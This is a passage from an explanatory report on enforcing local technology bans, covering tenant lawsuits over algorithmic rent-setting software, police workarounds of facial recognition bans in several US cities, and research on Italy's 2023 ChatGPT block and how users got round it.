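| Seattle | Nicolas v. Essex, RealPage and Yardi; Romano v. UDR and RealPage | July 2025 | Up to $7,500 per violation |

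Greystar, Willow Bridge, UDR and Essex are large landlords or property managers, and Yardi is a rival of RealPage. The tenants' cases began one to two years after the bans took effect. They were only weeks old when Morgan Lewis surveyed them on 21 August 2026, and its bulletin records no judgment or settlement in any of them. Yiyao Liu's case, which concerns a building in West Philadelphia, was the first known case under Philadelphia's ban, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A property manager used rent price-setting algorithms that were banned in Philly* (2026).

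A tenant cannot see which program a landlord uses or what data the program uses. The plaintiffs got much of their evidence from the older antitrust cases over RealPage, in which landlords had to answer questions under court rules. According to the trade news site Multifamily Dive, Jacob Keller, who rented from UDR in San Diego, relies on UDR's admission in a case brought by Washington, D.C., that it had used RealPage's software.

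That kind of admission covers only part of what a tenant has to prove. Morgan Lewis points out that a landlord may not have used the forbidden functions at every building throughout the period, even if it subscribed to RealPage. Software companies were also changing their products as the bans came into force, so how much an owner owes may depend on when its building stopped using competitors' private data. Keller signed a lease around May 2025 and San Diego's ban took effect on 21 June, so UDR could argue that it set Keller's rent before the ban applied. But the suit is a class action, and other tenants may have signed later.

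Landlords can also challenge the bans themselves. Morgan Lewis suggests arguing that a city had no authority to pass its ordinance, that the penalties are excessive, or that the ordinance punishes conduct retroactively.

The laws differ on who can sue the software's seller. Philadelphia bans both providing the software and paying for it, according to Multifamily Dive, and Liu's suit names RealPage alongside the property manager. San Francisco also bans selling it, but tenants can sue only over a landlord's use. Under the city's *Sec. 37.10C*, only the City Attorney can take the seller to court.

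San Francisco's supervisors extended the right to sue landlords to tenants' rights organisations from 6 October 2025, according to the San Francisco Rent Board's *Update to Algorithmic Devices Law*. A nonprofit group can compare reports from tenants in many buildings, and it does not have to worry about its own lease renewal. Tenants and groups that win also recover their legal fees, which matters because $1,000 a month for one flat would not pay for a lawsuit against a national landlord. Philadelphia also provides for legal fees, and it gives tenants four years to sue from when a reasonably diligent person should have discovered the violation, according to the City of Philadelphia's *Bill No. 240823*.

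Two governments in Washington State combined lawsuits with some work by officials. Seattle put a city department in charge of explaining its ban to landlords and asked for a report by the end of January 2026, according to local public radio station KUOW. King County, which includes Seattle, lets renters claim up to $7,500 per violation, plus their losses and legal fees. The county also told its executive to prepare a study of enforcement by 15 July 2026, nine months after the ban took effect (King County, 2025).

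### Providence's case against a landlord

Under Providence's law, by contrast, the city solicitor brings the cases, though the first one began with tenants. Audubon Capital Partners, a Boston private equity firm, bought a building called 95 Lofts in January 2026, and in March tenants sent council members their renewal offers and messages from management. Bisnow's *Providence Sues Landlord, Alleging Algorithm Drove 44% Rent Hike* reports that two renters faced an increase from $2,554 to $3,684 a month for a 12-month lease. Going month to month would have cost them about $14,000.

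The management had also told tenants in writing that "lease rates are generated through a dynamic pricing system" and that the system considered market conditions and the number of flats likely to fall vacant, according to Providence City Council's *Providence Files First Enforcement Action Under Rent-Setting Algorithm Ban* (2026). The city filed its complaint on 6 May 2026, about two months after the tenants came forward.

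This is unusually direct evidence, because landlords seldom tell tenants that software set the rent, but it may not be enough. The complaint alleges that Audubon coordinated rents through an algorithmic device, and the message does not show where the system got its information on market conditions. A program that used only public listings and the building's own vacancies could have produced the same sentence and perhaps the same increase. The city would need the software's records to show that the program used other landlords' data.

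Audubon was due in municipal court on 1 June according to City of Providence (2026), but on 22 June according to The Boston Globe, as cited by Bisnow. Morgan Lewis still listed the case as open in August.

### Police and their councils

Under police bans, the council monitors compliance, mostly by reading the police's own records. San Francisco's supervisors, for example, rely on each department's log of unrequested results. If an officer leaves a search out of the log, the supervisors won't learn of it unless a journalist, a defence lawyer or another agency finds it. In the case described earlier, San Francisco police used the results of a search that another agency had run, and no known penalty followed.

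The people affected are also badly placed to complain. A tenant who is suspicious of the landlord's software has money at stake and may find a lawyer willing to work for the fees. But a person whom police found through a forbidden search may not know about it, and will be more worried about the criminal charge. State laws that require police to tell defendants about a search help, because defence lawyers have a reason to use the information.

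Even if a council learned that its police department had violated a ban, a fine would be a weak tool because it would only move money within the city's own budget. The council can instead hold a public hearing, refuse to buy equipment or cut the department's funding, but these are political decisions, and a council that wants good relations with its police can decide to do nothing.

### What a violation can cost

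Suppose a San Francisco landlord uses forbidden software to set the rents of 200 flats for 12 months. The ordinance treats each month and each flat as a separate violation, for a total of 2,400. Each violation can cost the landlord up to $1,000, so the landlord could owe up to $2.4 million, plus the tenants' losses and legal fees.

That figure is the most a court can award. A landlord could dispute it by arguing that the ordinance counts months and flats separately instead of multiplying them, which would give 212 violations and a maximum of $212,000. Morgan Lewis reads the ordinance as multiplying them, which is the more natural reading.

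Small differences in how a law counts violations matter more than the size of the fine. The table applies four rent laws to the same 200 flats over a year, with New York City's hiring law for comparison.

| Law | Who can bring a case | How violations are counted | Maximum for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | City Attorney, tenants, tenants' groups | Each flat, each month | $2.4 million |
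| San Diego | Tenants | Each rental property, each month | $2.4 million if each flat is a property; $12,000 if the building is one |
| Philadelphia | Tenants | Each flat | $400,000 if each flat counts once, or three times the tenants' losses |
| Providence | City solicitor | Each day | $182,500 if the building is one violation |
| New York City hiring law | City agency | Each day, otherwise unclear | $547,500 if the employer commits one violation a day |

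The hiring law's fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. According to *Null Compliance*, the law does not make clear whether a violation means one hiring system, one job advertisement or one applicant. If it means one system, an employer that used one unaudited tool every day for a year would owe at most $547,500. If it means one applicant, a single day with 1,000 applications could cost $500,000 to $1.5 million. An employer's lawyer therefore cannot calculate the risk, but can see that the agency has rarely taken action.

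The chance of paying a fine matters as much as its size. If the software adds $100 a month to the rent of each of the 200 flats, the landlord gains $240,000 in a year. San Francisco's maximum penalty is ten times that, so it would deter a landlord who thought the chance of paying it was more than one in ten. In Providence, with one violation a day, the landlord would come out ahead even if the city always caught it and the court always imposed the full fine. The example ignores legal costs and court orders to stop, which would make both cities' laws somewhat stronger deterrents.

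Employers may keep quiet about hiring tools for a similar reason. *Null Compliance* argues that federal or private discrimination cases can cost far more than the city's fines. The one federal settlement it cites over hiring software was for $365,000, which is less than the city's yearly maximum. But the employer in that case, whose software automatically rejected all older applicants, did pay, while the city's maximum remains theoretical until the agency starts to impose fines regularly.

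### Antitrust settlements without a ban

Renters have won far more money from general antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree on prices and does not mention software. In late 2022 and early 2023 they filed class actions against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, according to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The cases were eventually combined in a federal court in Nashville, Tennessee.

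The first large settlements came in October 2025, when 26 property companies agreed to pay more than $141 million. Rico (2025) reported that Greystar, the country's largest landlord, would pay $50 million of it. On 15 October 2026 the court gave final approval to 37 settlements with 41 defendants, worth $359,925,000, according to *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, a page by Hausfeld, one of the law firms that represented the renters. Anyone who rented a flat in a building licensed to use RealPage's pricing software between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025 has until 29 January 2027 to claim a share.

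Renters won this money without needing a local ban, and the settlements cover cities that never passed one. The companies that settled in 2025 also agreed to stop sharing nonpublic information with RealPage. The total is less impressive because it covers seven years and the whole country. At San Francisco's maximum penalty, one year of use across about 30,000 flats would produce the same total.

The settlements also leave the legal question open because the defendants deny wrongdoing and the court did not rule on the allegations, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas renters* (2026). A landlord that starts using similar software could make the same arguments, and renters would again have to prove an agreement. Tenants don't have to prove one under the local bans, but only a few places have passed them.

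Public authorities have collected much less than the renters' lawyers have. The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage included no payment. Washington, D.C., sued RealPage and 14 landlords in 2023, and in June 2026 two of the landlords, Avenue5 Residential and Bell Partners, agreed to pay a combined $1.4 million. A judge has since cancelled the 29 March 2027 trial date for the rest of that case, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. Renters' separate case against Yardi is also unfinished. A federal judge in Washington State largely refused to end it early and let the renters seek evidence from landlords, according to Law360's *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit*.

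The private settlements may now limit other cases. A federal judge in Tennessee ruled that the attorneys general of five jurisdictions, including New Jersey and Maryland, could still seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords. They could not seek damages for their residents because renters had already settled those claims, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*.

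Greystar could make a similar argument against the tenants suing it in San Francisco and Philadelphia. The antitrust settlements cover rents up to 21 November 2025, when San Francisco's ban had been in force for 13 months and Philadelphia's for nine. If a court held that renters who stayed in the settlement had also given up their claims under the local bans, the new cases could not cover those months. For later months, tenants would have to show that the software was still using private data after Greystar had agreed to stop supplying it.

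## How police kept access to facial recognition

Police under a facial recognition ban can send a photograph to officers in a town without one, as police in San Francisco and Austin did. In New Orleans, a private camera network sent matches to officers' phones. Police in three other cities have said that their bans let them accept facial recognition results from outsiders.

### Requests from San Francisco and Austin

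The fullest record comes from the San Francisco Police Department (2023). In February 2023 it sent the Board of Supervisors a list of the searches its officers had requested since the ban took effect in July 2019. In May 2020 an officer it calls Officer A asked an analyst at a regional intelligence centre, where local, state and federal agencies pool information, to search for suspects in two robberies and an assault. In June 2021 Officer B sent footage of a stabbing to an investigator at such a centre and, six days later, to the police in neighbouring Daly City. None of the searches found a match. The department reported a total of four requests but described five.

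Officer A may not have known that the requests were unlawful, because the department held its first training on the ban in September 2020, 14 months after it took effect. Officer B had less of an excuse, because a bulletin sent to all officers in January 2021 stated that the ban covered facial recognition results from outside agencies, with very narrow exceptions. Officer B sent the stabbing footage almost five months later. The searches did not help the investigation. Another San Francisco officer recognised the suspect after the department circulated three alerts, and the district attorney charged the man.

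Police spokesperson Evan Sernoffsky conceded in 2024 that the requests had violated the ban, according to the local news site SFist. He said the officers had acted without authorisation but would not say whether the department had disciplined them. That July, the nonprofit Secure Justice sued the department, arguing that the practice was more widespread than the police admitted. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports six admitted violations.

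MacMillan's 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, which drew attention to the San Francisco requests, also found at least 13 requests by Austin police, some of which succeeded. Austin officers emailed David Wilson, an officer in Leander, a nearby suburb with no ban. Wilson ran their photographs through Leander's account with Clearview AI, which builds its database by copying faces from the public internet, and usually emailed back the results. One Austin officer replied to a set of photographs with "That's him! Thank you very much," according to PetaPixel's *Police Are Getting Around Legally Banned Facial Recognition* (2024). Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do* reports that some of these searches led to arrests.

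Clearview forbids customers to share their accounts, but Wilson needed to share only the results. The company's chief executive has promised to try to stop customers from exporting results. Austin said the city had not known about the requests and was investigating.

### Circulating a photograph

An officer can get a facial recognition search without asking for one. After a 2020 San Francisco bulletin about a man suspected of firing a gun, the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center ran a search using software called PhotoMatch. The centre's director, Mike Sena, told The Markup for *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) that the city's ban did not apply to the centre, and that it ran a facial recognition search whenever it received a request to identify someone. San Francisco police said that several officers had recognised the suspect before the match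 arrived, and that the department would not be able to use such matches in future.

Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney, told the *Washington Post* that police send out "be on the lookout" messages with suspects' faces as an unspoken request for a search. Sernoffsky called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory" and denied that officers did it routinely. Boudin's claim is hard to prove, but the officers' intentions matter less if, as Sena's account suggests, the centre searches for every face that police ask it to identify. An ordinary bulletin from San Francisco would then set off a search even if the officer who wrote it never thought of facial recognition.

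The department's list therefore leaves out some searches, possibly most of them. It counts only requests in which an officer explicitly asked for facial recognition, so it omits the three alerts about the stabbing, which went to other agencies as well as to colleagues.

The centre's records would show how many San Francisco photographs it searched. EFF asked the police for documents about facial recognition and about their relationship with the centre. The city's public records appeals body ruled unanimously that the police had not responded adequately and ordered them to search again within five days.

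### What officials thought their bans allowed

Police in some cities believed they could legally get outside help with facial recognition. The Markup examined 17 bans and found six cities where officials said police could still obtain facial recognition results from someone else. Three of the six are in Massachusetts. Easthampton's police spokesperson said officers could use a match from another law enforcement agency but not from a business. Northampton's police chief, Jody Kasper, said officers there could use matches from either. In Boston, an aide to Michelle Wu, the councillor who wrote the ban, confirmed that police might have access through other agencies.

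The others were Pittsburgh, Madison, and Alameda in California. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts databases and programs run by other government bodies. An assistant city manager in Alameda testified that police might benefit from the software during a crime spree involving the FBI, but that the city would not pay for it or directly seek it. Madison's police spokesperson said officers could use facial recognition provided by businesses. This seems to conflict with the city's ordinance, which also bans "information derived from a face surveillance system", according to IAPP's *Wisconsin city bans facial recognition technology*.

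Kasper's reading of the Northampton ban is also open to dispute. Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), pointed out that the code forbids using city resources for facial recognition, and that those resources include officers' working time. On this view, even reading an emailed match would break the law. But officers follow their chief's interpretation until a court or the council corrects it.

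These officials described what they thought police could do, so the survey does not measure how often police did it. The police may not know how often they did it either. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts told The Markup that police can have difficulty tracking where their tips come from and being sure that nobody used facial recognition. Rite Aid, Home Depot and Walmart had all used or tested it in their shops, and an officer who gets a shoplifter's name from a shop's security guard may not ask how the guard got it.

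In a New York lawsuit, a teenager named Ousmane Bah alleged that Apple's security firm had linked his name to footage of someone else stealing from Apple's shops. New York police arrested him and quickly realised they had the wrong person. According to the suit, an officer said a facial recognition system had probably made the mistake. Apple denies using facial recognition in its shops. If Bah's account is right, a private company's software led to an arrest without the police running a facial recognition search.

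### Live alerts in New Orleans

Private businesses and residents have played a much larger part in New Orleans. The city replaced its ban with a conditional ban in July 2022. The new ordinance limited police to searches in specific cases of violent crime (Agaro, 2025, *Project Dystopia*) and barred them from using facial recognition as a "surveillance tool" (Stanley, 2026, *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*). Live facial recognition, which checks every passer-by, does not fit either rule.

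The system belongs to Project NOLA, a nonprofit that Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded in 2009. Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) describes how it works. More than 5,000 cameras on private property send video to the nonprofit, and their hosts pay a yearly connection fee. Lagarde added live facial recognition in 2022, and about 200 cameras now have it. The watchlists hold about 250 people. Some are wanted by the authorities, and Lagarde adds others who appear to be involved in serious crime. On busy days the system produces hundreds of hits.

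From early 2023 until April 2025, the network sent alerts directly to officers' phones through an app. At least 34 arrests followed, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation*. The police reported none of them to the city council, and none appeared in the quarterly reports that the ordinance required. Stanley of the ACLU says nobody told the people arrested that facial recognition had played a part.

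It is less clear how many people in the police department knew. Lagarde told a reporter that Project NOLA had been open about the technology from the start. But the department had no contract with the organisation, and officers dealt with its staff through personal phones, calls, texts and emails. According to the local radio station ALT 92.3, police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick said in a television interview that the pause in April 2025 came after the discovery that some officers had downloaded the app. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025) reports that *Washington Post* reporters were also asking the police about the legality of the alerts at the time. The reports to the council had not brought the matter to light.

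The pause did not end the collaboration. Lagarde said in December 2025 that Project NOLA keeps track of the people police are looking for and sends "unsolicited" tips when a camera detects one. Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher, obtained thousands of pages of police records, including emails that indicate officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of suspects in November 2025, seven months after the pause. One officer wanted footage of a suspect from before a robbery. The department dismissed Wollenweber's complaints about the officers who had sent photographs, on the grounds that a request to Project NOLA was not a "use" of facial recognition.

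In one email, on 5 November 2025, Lagarde told a detective that Kirkpatrick had visited the previous day and that the detective's account was active again. Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans police, LFR alerts still suspended* reports that police regained remote viewing and playback after that meeting, while the facial recognition alerts stayed off. The account may therefore have given the detective only ordinary video. The photographs are stronger evidence, because Project NOLA can search its recordings for a face.

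Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, called the arrangement a possible "shell game". The US Supreme Court has required a warrant when police track a person continuously with technology, and Calo worries that police could avoid this requirement by leaving the tracking to private volunteers. Lagarde argues that the private network is more accountable than a public one because any host who objects can unplug the camera. People walking past the cameras do not have that option.

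Kirkpatrick wants police to have live facial recognition but would prefer the city to control it, and asked the council to loosen the rules. The council put off a decision in September 2025, as Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reported. A proposal to regulate police use of private networks failed to advance. Plans for a city-owned system also stalled, according to Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana, because of fears that state or federal agencies would take control of it, so the city has "defaulted to a private model".

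When New Orleans police stopped taking alerts, Louisiana State Police and federal agencies went on receiving them, which Kirkpatrick called a "double standard", according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. A state trooper can arrest someone in the French Quarter after an alert that a city officer is not allowed to accept. City officers who work with state or federal agents could also benefit from a match without receiving it themselves, but there is little evidence on how often this happens.

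### Milwaukee's ban and its older cases

Milwaukee's police had other agencies run facial recognition searches for them before any local rule restricted the practice. The ACLU of Wisconsin became curious in 2024, when a state appeals court decision mentioned facial recognition. In April 2025 the department told the Fire and Police Commission, which oversees it, that it had been sending requests to other agencies for two or three years. According to Jannene, suburban police departments ran searches for the city, and Milwaukee's police said the technology had helped them identify suspects in a March 2024 homicide.

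At the same meeting the department proposed to get facial recognition software from the company Biometrica in exchange for 2.5 million booking photographs. Eleven members of the city council wrote to the police chief opposing the proposal. In November 2025 the ACLU learned that the police had used searches run by other police forces in 18 investigations.

The commissioners did not realise this was still going on. At a meeting on 5 February 2026, commissioner Krissie Fung asked whether the practice was continuing, and a police inspector replied that officers were using it "as needed". Another commissioner, Bree Spencer, said this was news to her. The next day the chief, Jeffrey Norman, announced a directive banning all members of the department from using facial recognition until the department had a formal policy. The Milwaukee Police Association, the officers' union, objected that the change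 risked "shifting that danger onto Milwaukee residents", according to TMJ4's *Milwaukee police chief to ban department's use of facial recognition technology*. The county sheriff's office also dropped its plans with Biometrica. Both agencies told WUWM that spring that nothing had changed since.

The chief's directive does not affect prosecutions that began with an earlier search. In September 2026 the Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service reported that some were still in progress. The county's deputy district attorney, Matthew Torbenson, described a home invasion and sexual assault from 2021. Another agency's software had produced about five possible suspects from surveillance footage. Investigators focused on one after gathering other evidence, including an identification by his former spouse. Prosecutors gave the defence all the names.

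The district attorney, Kent Lovern, said his office passes on whatever information about facial recognition it receives, but what it receives depends on what the police put in their reports. *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (Holmes, 2026) reports that the ACLU examined 16 cases the police had chosen as examples for city commissions and found that some of the police reports did not mention facial recognition. Some defence lawyers told the ACLU that they had not received the information either. The state public defender's office trains its lawyers to watch for phrases such as "investigative lead", which may mean that police ran a facial recognition search.

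Nobody can reconstruct the full number of requests, because the department told the ACLU that it did not track them by investigation, and it has logs only from 2024 onwards. When the city searched its email for "facial recognition", it found 196,688 messages from 2020 to 2025. Defendants whom police identified with facial recognition before the logs began may never learn that it was used.

### How the numbers compare

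The table compares these figures with the number of searches in New York, where police may use facial recognition. The New York figure is old and comes from a campaign site, Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*.

| City | Rule at the time | Recorded use | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Ban, which police read as covering outside results | 5 requests, no matches | July 2019 to February 2023 |
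| Austin | Ban that also covers most outside results | At least 13 requests, some leading to arrests | 2020 to 2024 |
| New Orleans | Searches allowed only in specific violent crime cases | At least 34 arrests after live alerts | Early 2023 to April 2025 |
| Milwaukee | No ban | Borrowed searches in 18 investigations | Up to November 2025 |
| New York | No ban | More than 22,000 searches | 2016 to 2019 |

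New York's total averages about 5,500 searches a year, or 15 a day. San Francisco has about a tenth of New York's population, so at the same rate its police would have run nearly 2,000 searches in the three and a half years their list covers, but they recorded five. The same calculation for Austin gives about 2,400 searches over four years, against 13 on record. If the records were complete, the bans would have stopped more than 99% of the searches that New York's rate implies.

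Comparing Austin with New York overstates the effect of Austin's ban, however, because New York's police have their own system and a team to run it. A department that has to ask its neighbours for searches would run fewer of them even without a ban. Milwaukee was in that position, and its known total is 18 investigations. Austin is a larger city with a total of 13, so its ban may have had some effect, but the gap is far smaller than the one between 13 and New York's 2,400. The Austin and Milwaukee totals are also incomplete.

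Official records can be badly misleading. The New Orleans police department's quarterly reports implied that live alerts had led to no arrests, when there had been at least 34. In Austin, the evidence included emails between officers, but a request made by phone would have left no email. Each figure for a city with a ban is therefore a minimum. The figures are enough to establish that some officers knew of a way round the rule and used it, and that in Austin it sometimes worked, but not how often this happened.

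To match New York's rate, San Francisco police would have had to make about 390 unrecorded requests for each one on their list. That many explicit requests are unlikely to have stayed hidden, since analysts at the regional centre would have handled most of them. The centre more likely ran many searches on photographs that San Francisco police had sent it for identification. The ban therefore probably stopped most deliberate searches, but it may have done much less to stop searches that began with a bulletin.

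### Rules against outsourcing

EFF mainly recommends that cities forbid their employees to use results from outside systems as well as the city's own. The counts from San Francisco, Austin and Milwaukee cannot show whether this helps, because none comes from a city whose ban lacked such a clause. San Francisco's and Austin's bans already covered outside results, and Milwaukee had no ban.

The clause on outside results changed what happened after a search. In San Francisco, internal investigators looked into Officer A's requests, the city's Department of Police Accountability examined Officer B's, and a spokesperson eventually admitted that the requests were violations. In Northampton, the police chief thought outside results were lawful, so an officer who used them would have had nothing to report. The clause's effect also depended on how police interpreted it. Madison has such a clause,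 but its police still thought they could take matches from businesses. New Orleans police did not count requesting a search as using the technology, an argument that would fail in Berkeley, where the law also forbids requests.

Logging is meant to let a council check what officers do, and San Francisco requires it. The city's list of five requests is the most detailed public account of outsourcing under a ban, but the San Francisco Police Department submitted it almost three years after the first request. The department's website lists annual reports on licence plate readers and gunshot detectors for 2022, 2023 and 2024, but only one on facial recognition, the addendum for 2022. Officers may have stopped asking for searches, or the department may have stopped finding out about them.

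Detroit, which has no ban, publishes more about its use of facial recognition. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) gives the number of searches, the crimes under investigation and the number of leads. It also gives the number of searches that broke department policy, which was zero for 2025 up to 26 October. Frequent publication makes it easier to notice a sudden change, but the department still decides what counts as a violation, and the report doesn't cover searches that officers might ask another force to run.

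A better check would be for a council to compare its police department's log with the records of whoever runs the searches. The regional intelligence centre knows which agency sent each photograph, and Leander's police know whom they helped. Lagarde says Project NOLA requires a case number for every facial recognition request from law enforcement, and plans a website showing how many requests it gets and from which agencies. A council cannot force an outside agency to hand over its records, but it could make access to them a condition of any agreement to share data with its police.

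If courts excluded evidence from forbidden searches, officers would have much less reason to run them, since they would risk losing the case. But prosecutors seldom present the match itself in court. Police treat it as a lead, then build the case on a witness, a confession or a search of the suspect's home. To have any effect, the rule would have to exclude the evidence that police found by following the match. A judge would then have to decide whether police would have found the suspect anyway. San Francisco police argued that they would have in the 2020 gun case, saying that officers had recognised the man before the match came back.

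City councils generally do not write the rules of evidence for state criminal courts, so a state legislature would probably have to pass any rule excluding evidence from banned facial recognition searches. It would also have to require police to tell defendants about every search, including those by other agencies. Otherwise, a defense lawyer in a case like Milwaukee's would not know there was anything to exclude.

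In February 2026, Austin's council considered a measure requiring council approval for surveillance technology, including facial recognition (City of Austin, 2026). The city later adopted it as the TRUST Act, according to Strategic Partnerships' *Austin adopts TRUST Act as Texas cities split on license plate readers*. Requiring approval lets officials ask about outside searches before they allow a purchase, but Leander's officer ran the searches for Austin without the city buying anything.

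## Bans on access to chatbots

Bans on chatbots are easier to get round than bans on police use of facial recognition. A police officer who wanted a forbidden search needed a contact in another agency, but a chatbot user can disguise their location, switch to their own phone or open a different chatbot. In spring 2023, an order from Italy's data protection authority took ChatGPT offline in the country for about a month. New York City's schools blocked it on their networks that year, and Illinois banned chatbot therapy in 2025. Italy's ban was national, but this section includes it because researchers measured what people did when they lost access.

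### How Italy stopped ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The Garante's main objection was that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting large amounts of personal data to train its models. OpenAI then blocked Italian users, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Headlines called the measure a ban, although the Garante had not ordered anyone to block a website.

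The order worked as a conditional ban because the Garante soon set conditions for lifting it. Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), a statement dated 12 April, gave OpenAI until the end of the month to explain publicly how it used people's data and to ask new users to declare that they were adults. OpenAI also had to let people object to the use of their data in training, and correct or delete false statements that ChatGPT made about them. It had until 30 September to add an age check to keep out children under 13. None of the conditions limited what the model could do.

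ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after four weeks. DW reported that OpenAI had added an explanation of its data use to its website and given users some rights to opt out. The Garante described these as rights for European users, so the order changed the service outside Italy too. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Court of Rome annulled that decision in March 2026 because the Garante lacked jurisdiction, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026).

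### What happened to programmers' work

Programmers were among ChatGPT's early users, and many of them store their work on GitHub, a website that records every public change to a project and when it happened. Economists could therefore compare how Italians' activity on the site changed after the block with activity in nearby countries where ChatGPT still worked.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, April 2023) reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by around 50% in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. The 50% refers only to releases, which are finished versions of a program that a developer publishes for others to install, and only to users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. Their chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with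 an average of 2.4%. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and neither did the work of users who listed no organisation.

A year later the same economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), and reached a different conclusion. They followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the block and four after it. They found no significant change in overall output, but Italians resolved fewer reported bugs and other issues.

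Less experienced users, defined as those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, seemed to do better without ChatGPT. For two working days they were about 10% more likely to do some productive work on GitHub, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The evidence for increased activity is fairly weak, because most of it stopped being statistically significant once the economists corrected for testing many outcomes. The increase in accepted changes remained significant. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing beginners down, and cite a study in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect. They also accept that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

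Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, dispute this. They studied 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it ended, and compared Italians with similar users elsewhere. Italians' output fell by 6.4% during the block and returned to normal afterwards. The output of the newest quarter of users fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. More experienced users showed no significant change.

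| Study | Users | Period compared | Result during the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | Two working days before and after | Releases down about 50% among users with an organisation; broader measures unchanged |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and after | No overall change; newer users slightly more active |
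| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Output down 6.4%; down 15.2% among the newest users |

Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to show the effect of losing the tool, since software takes weeks to design, write and test. But their own figures show a drop of about 8% in the first week, which includes the four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The way the teams measured output also doesn't seem to explain the difference. Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each person did, while Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a person did anything that day, but the latter report similar results when they used counts. Part of the gap may come from the teams' different comparison countries and definitions of inexperience. It is still unclear whether losing access raised or lowered beginners'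 output.

Neither team could see who had been using ChatGPT. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) makes this criticism of the Kreitmeir and Raschky study and adds that some developers may have got round the block. Suppose, for example, that a third of Italian programmers used ChatGPT and half of those got round the block. Only one programmer in six would then have lost access, and an average fall of 6.4% across all programmers would mean that the output of those who lost it fell by about 38%. If every programmer had used ChatGPT and nobody had got round the block, the average fall among those who lost access would be 6.4%.

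Financial analysts provide clearer evidence that some people did stop. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used measures that detect AI-written text and found less of it in Italian analysts' work during the block. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. An earlier version of the paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, reported a wider gap between the prices at which traders would buy and sell Italian shares, particularly those with little analyst coverage. A wider gap makes trading more expensive and usually means investors are less sure what a share is worth.

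### Getting round the block

OpenAI had to work out which users were in Italy, but users could hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through a computer in another country. Instructions for doing so soon appeared online. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with other EU countries and found that Google searches about VPNs jumped on 3 April, the first working day after the block. Search interest, measured relative to other searches on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by 52 points, and the increase faded over the next three days. The economists think people stopped searching once they found a method that worked.

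They also looked at Tor, a free network that hides where a user is by passing traffic through several volunteers' computers. Ordinary use of Tor barely changed. Use of its bridges, unlisted entry points that are harder for websites to recognise and block, rose by about 9% over the working week.

These figures cannot show how many people regained access to ChatGPT, because searching for VPNs indicates only interest and the economists had no daily data on VPN use. Some people may have wanted a VPN for another reason, although the timing makes that unlikely for most of the increase. Kreitmeir and Raschky also point out that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work computers, so a freelance programmer at home may have regained access within an afternoon while a bank analyst remained without it at work.

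Bonabi and colleagues tried to account for VPNs by repeating their analysis with only the first week of the block, when they thought few people would have set one up yet. The results were similar. But VPN searches peaked at the start of that week, so the check probably excluded few of the people who bypassed the block. If many people bypassed it, the real effect of losing ChatGPT was larger than 6.4%.

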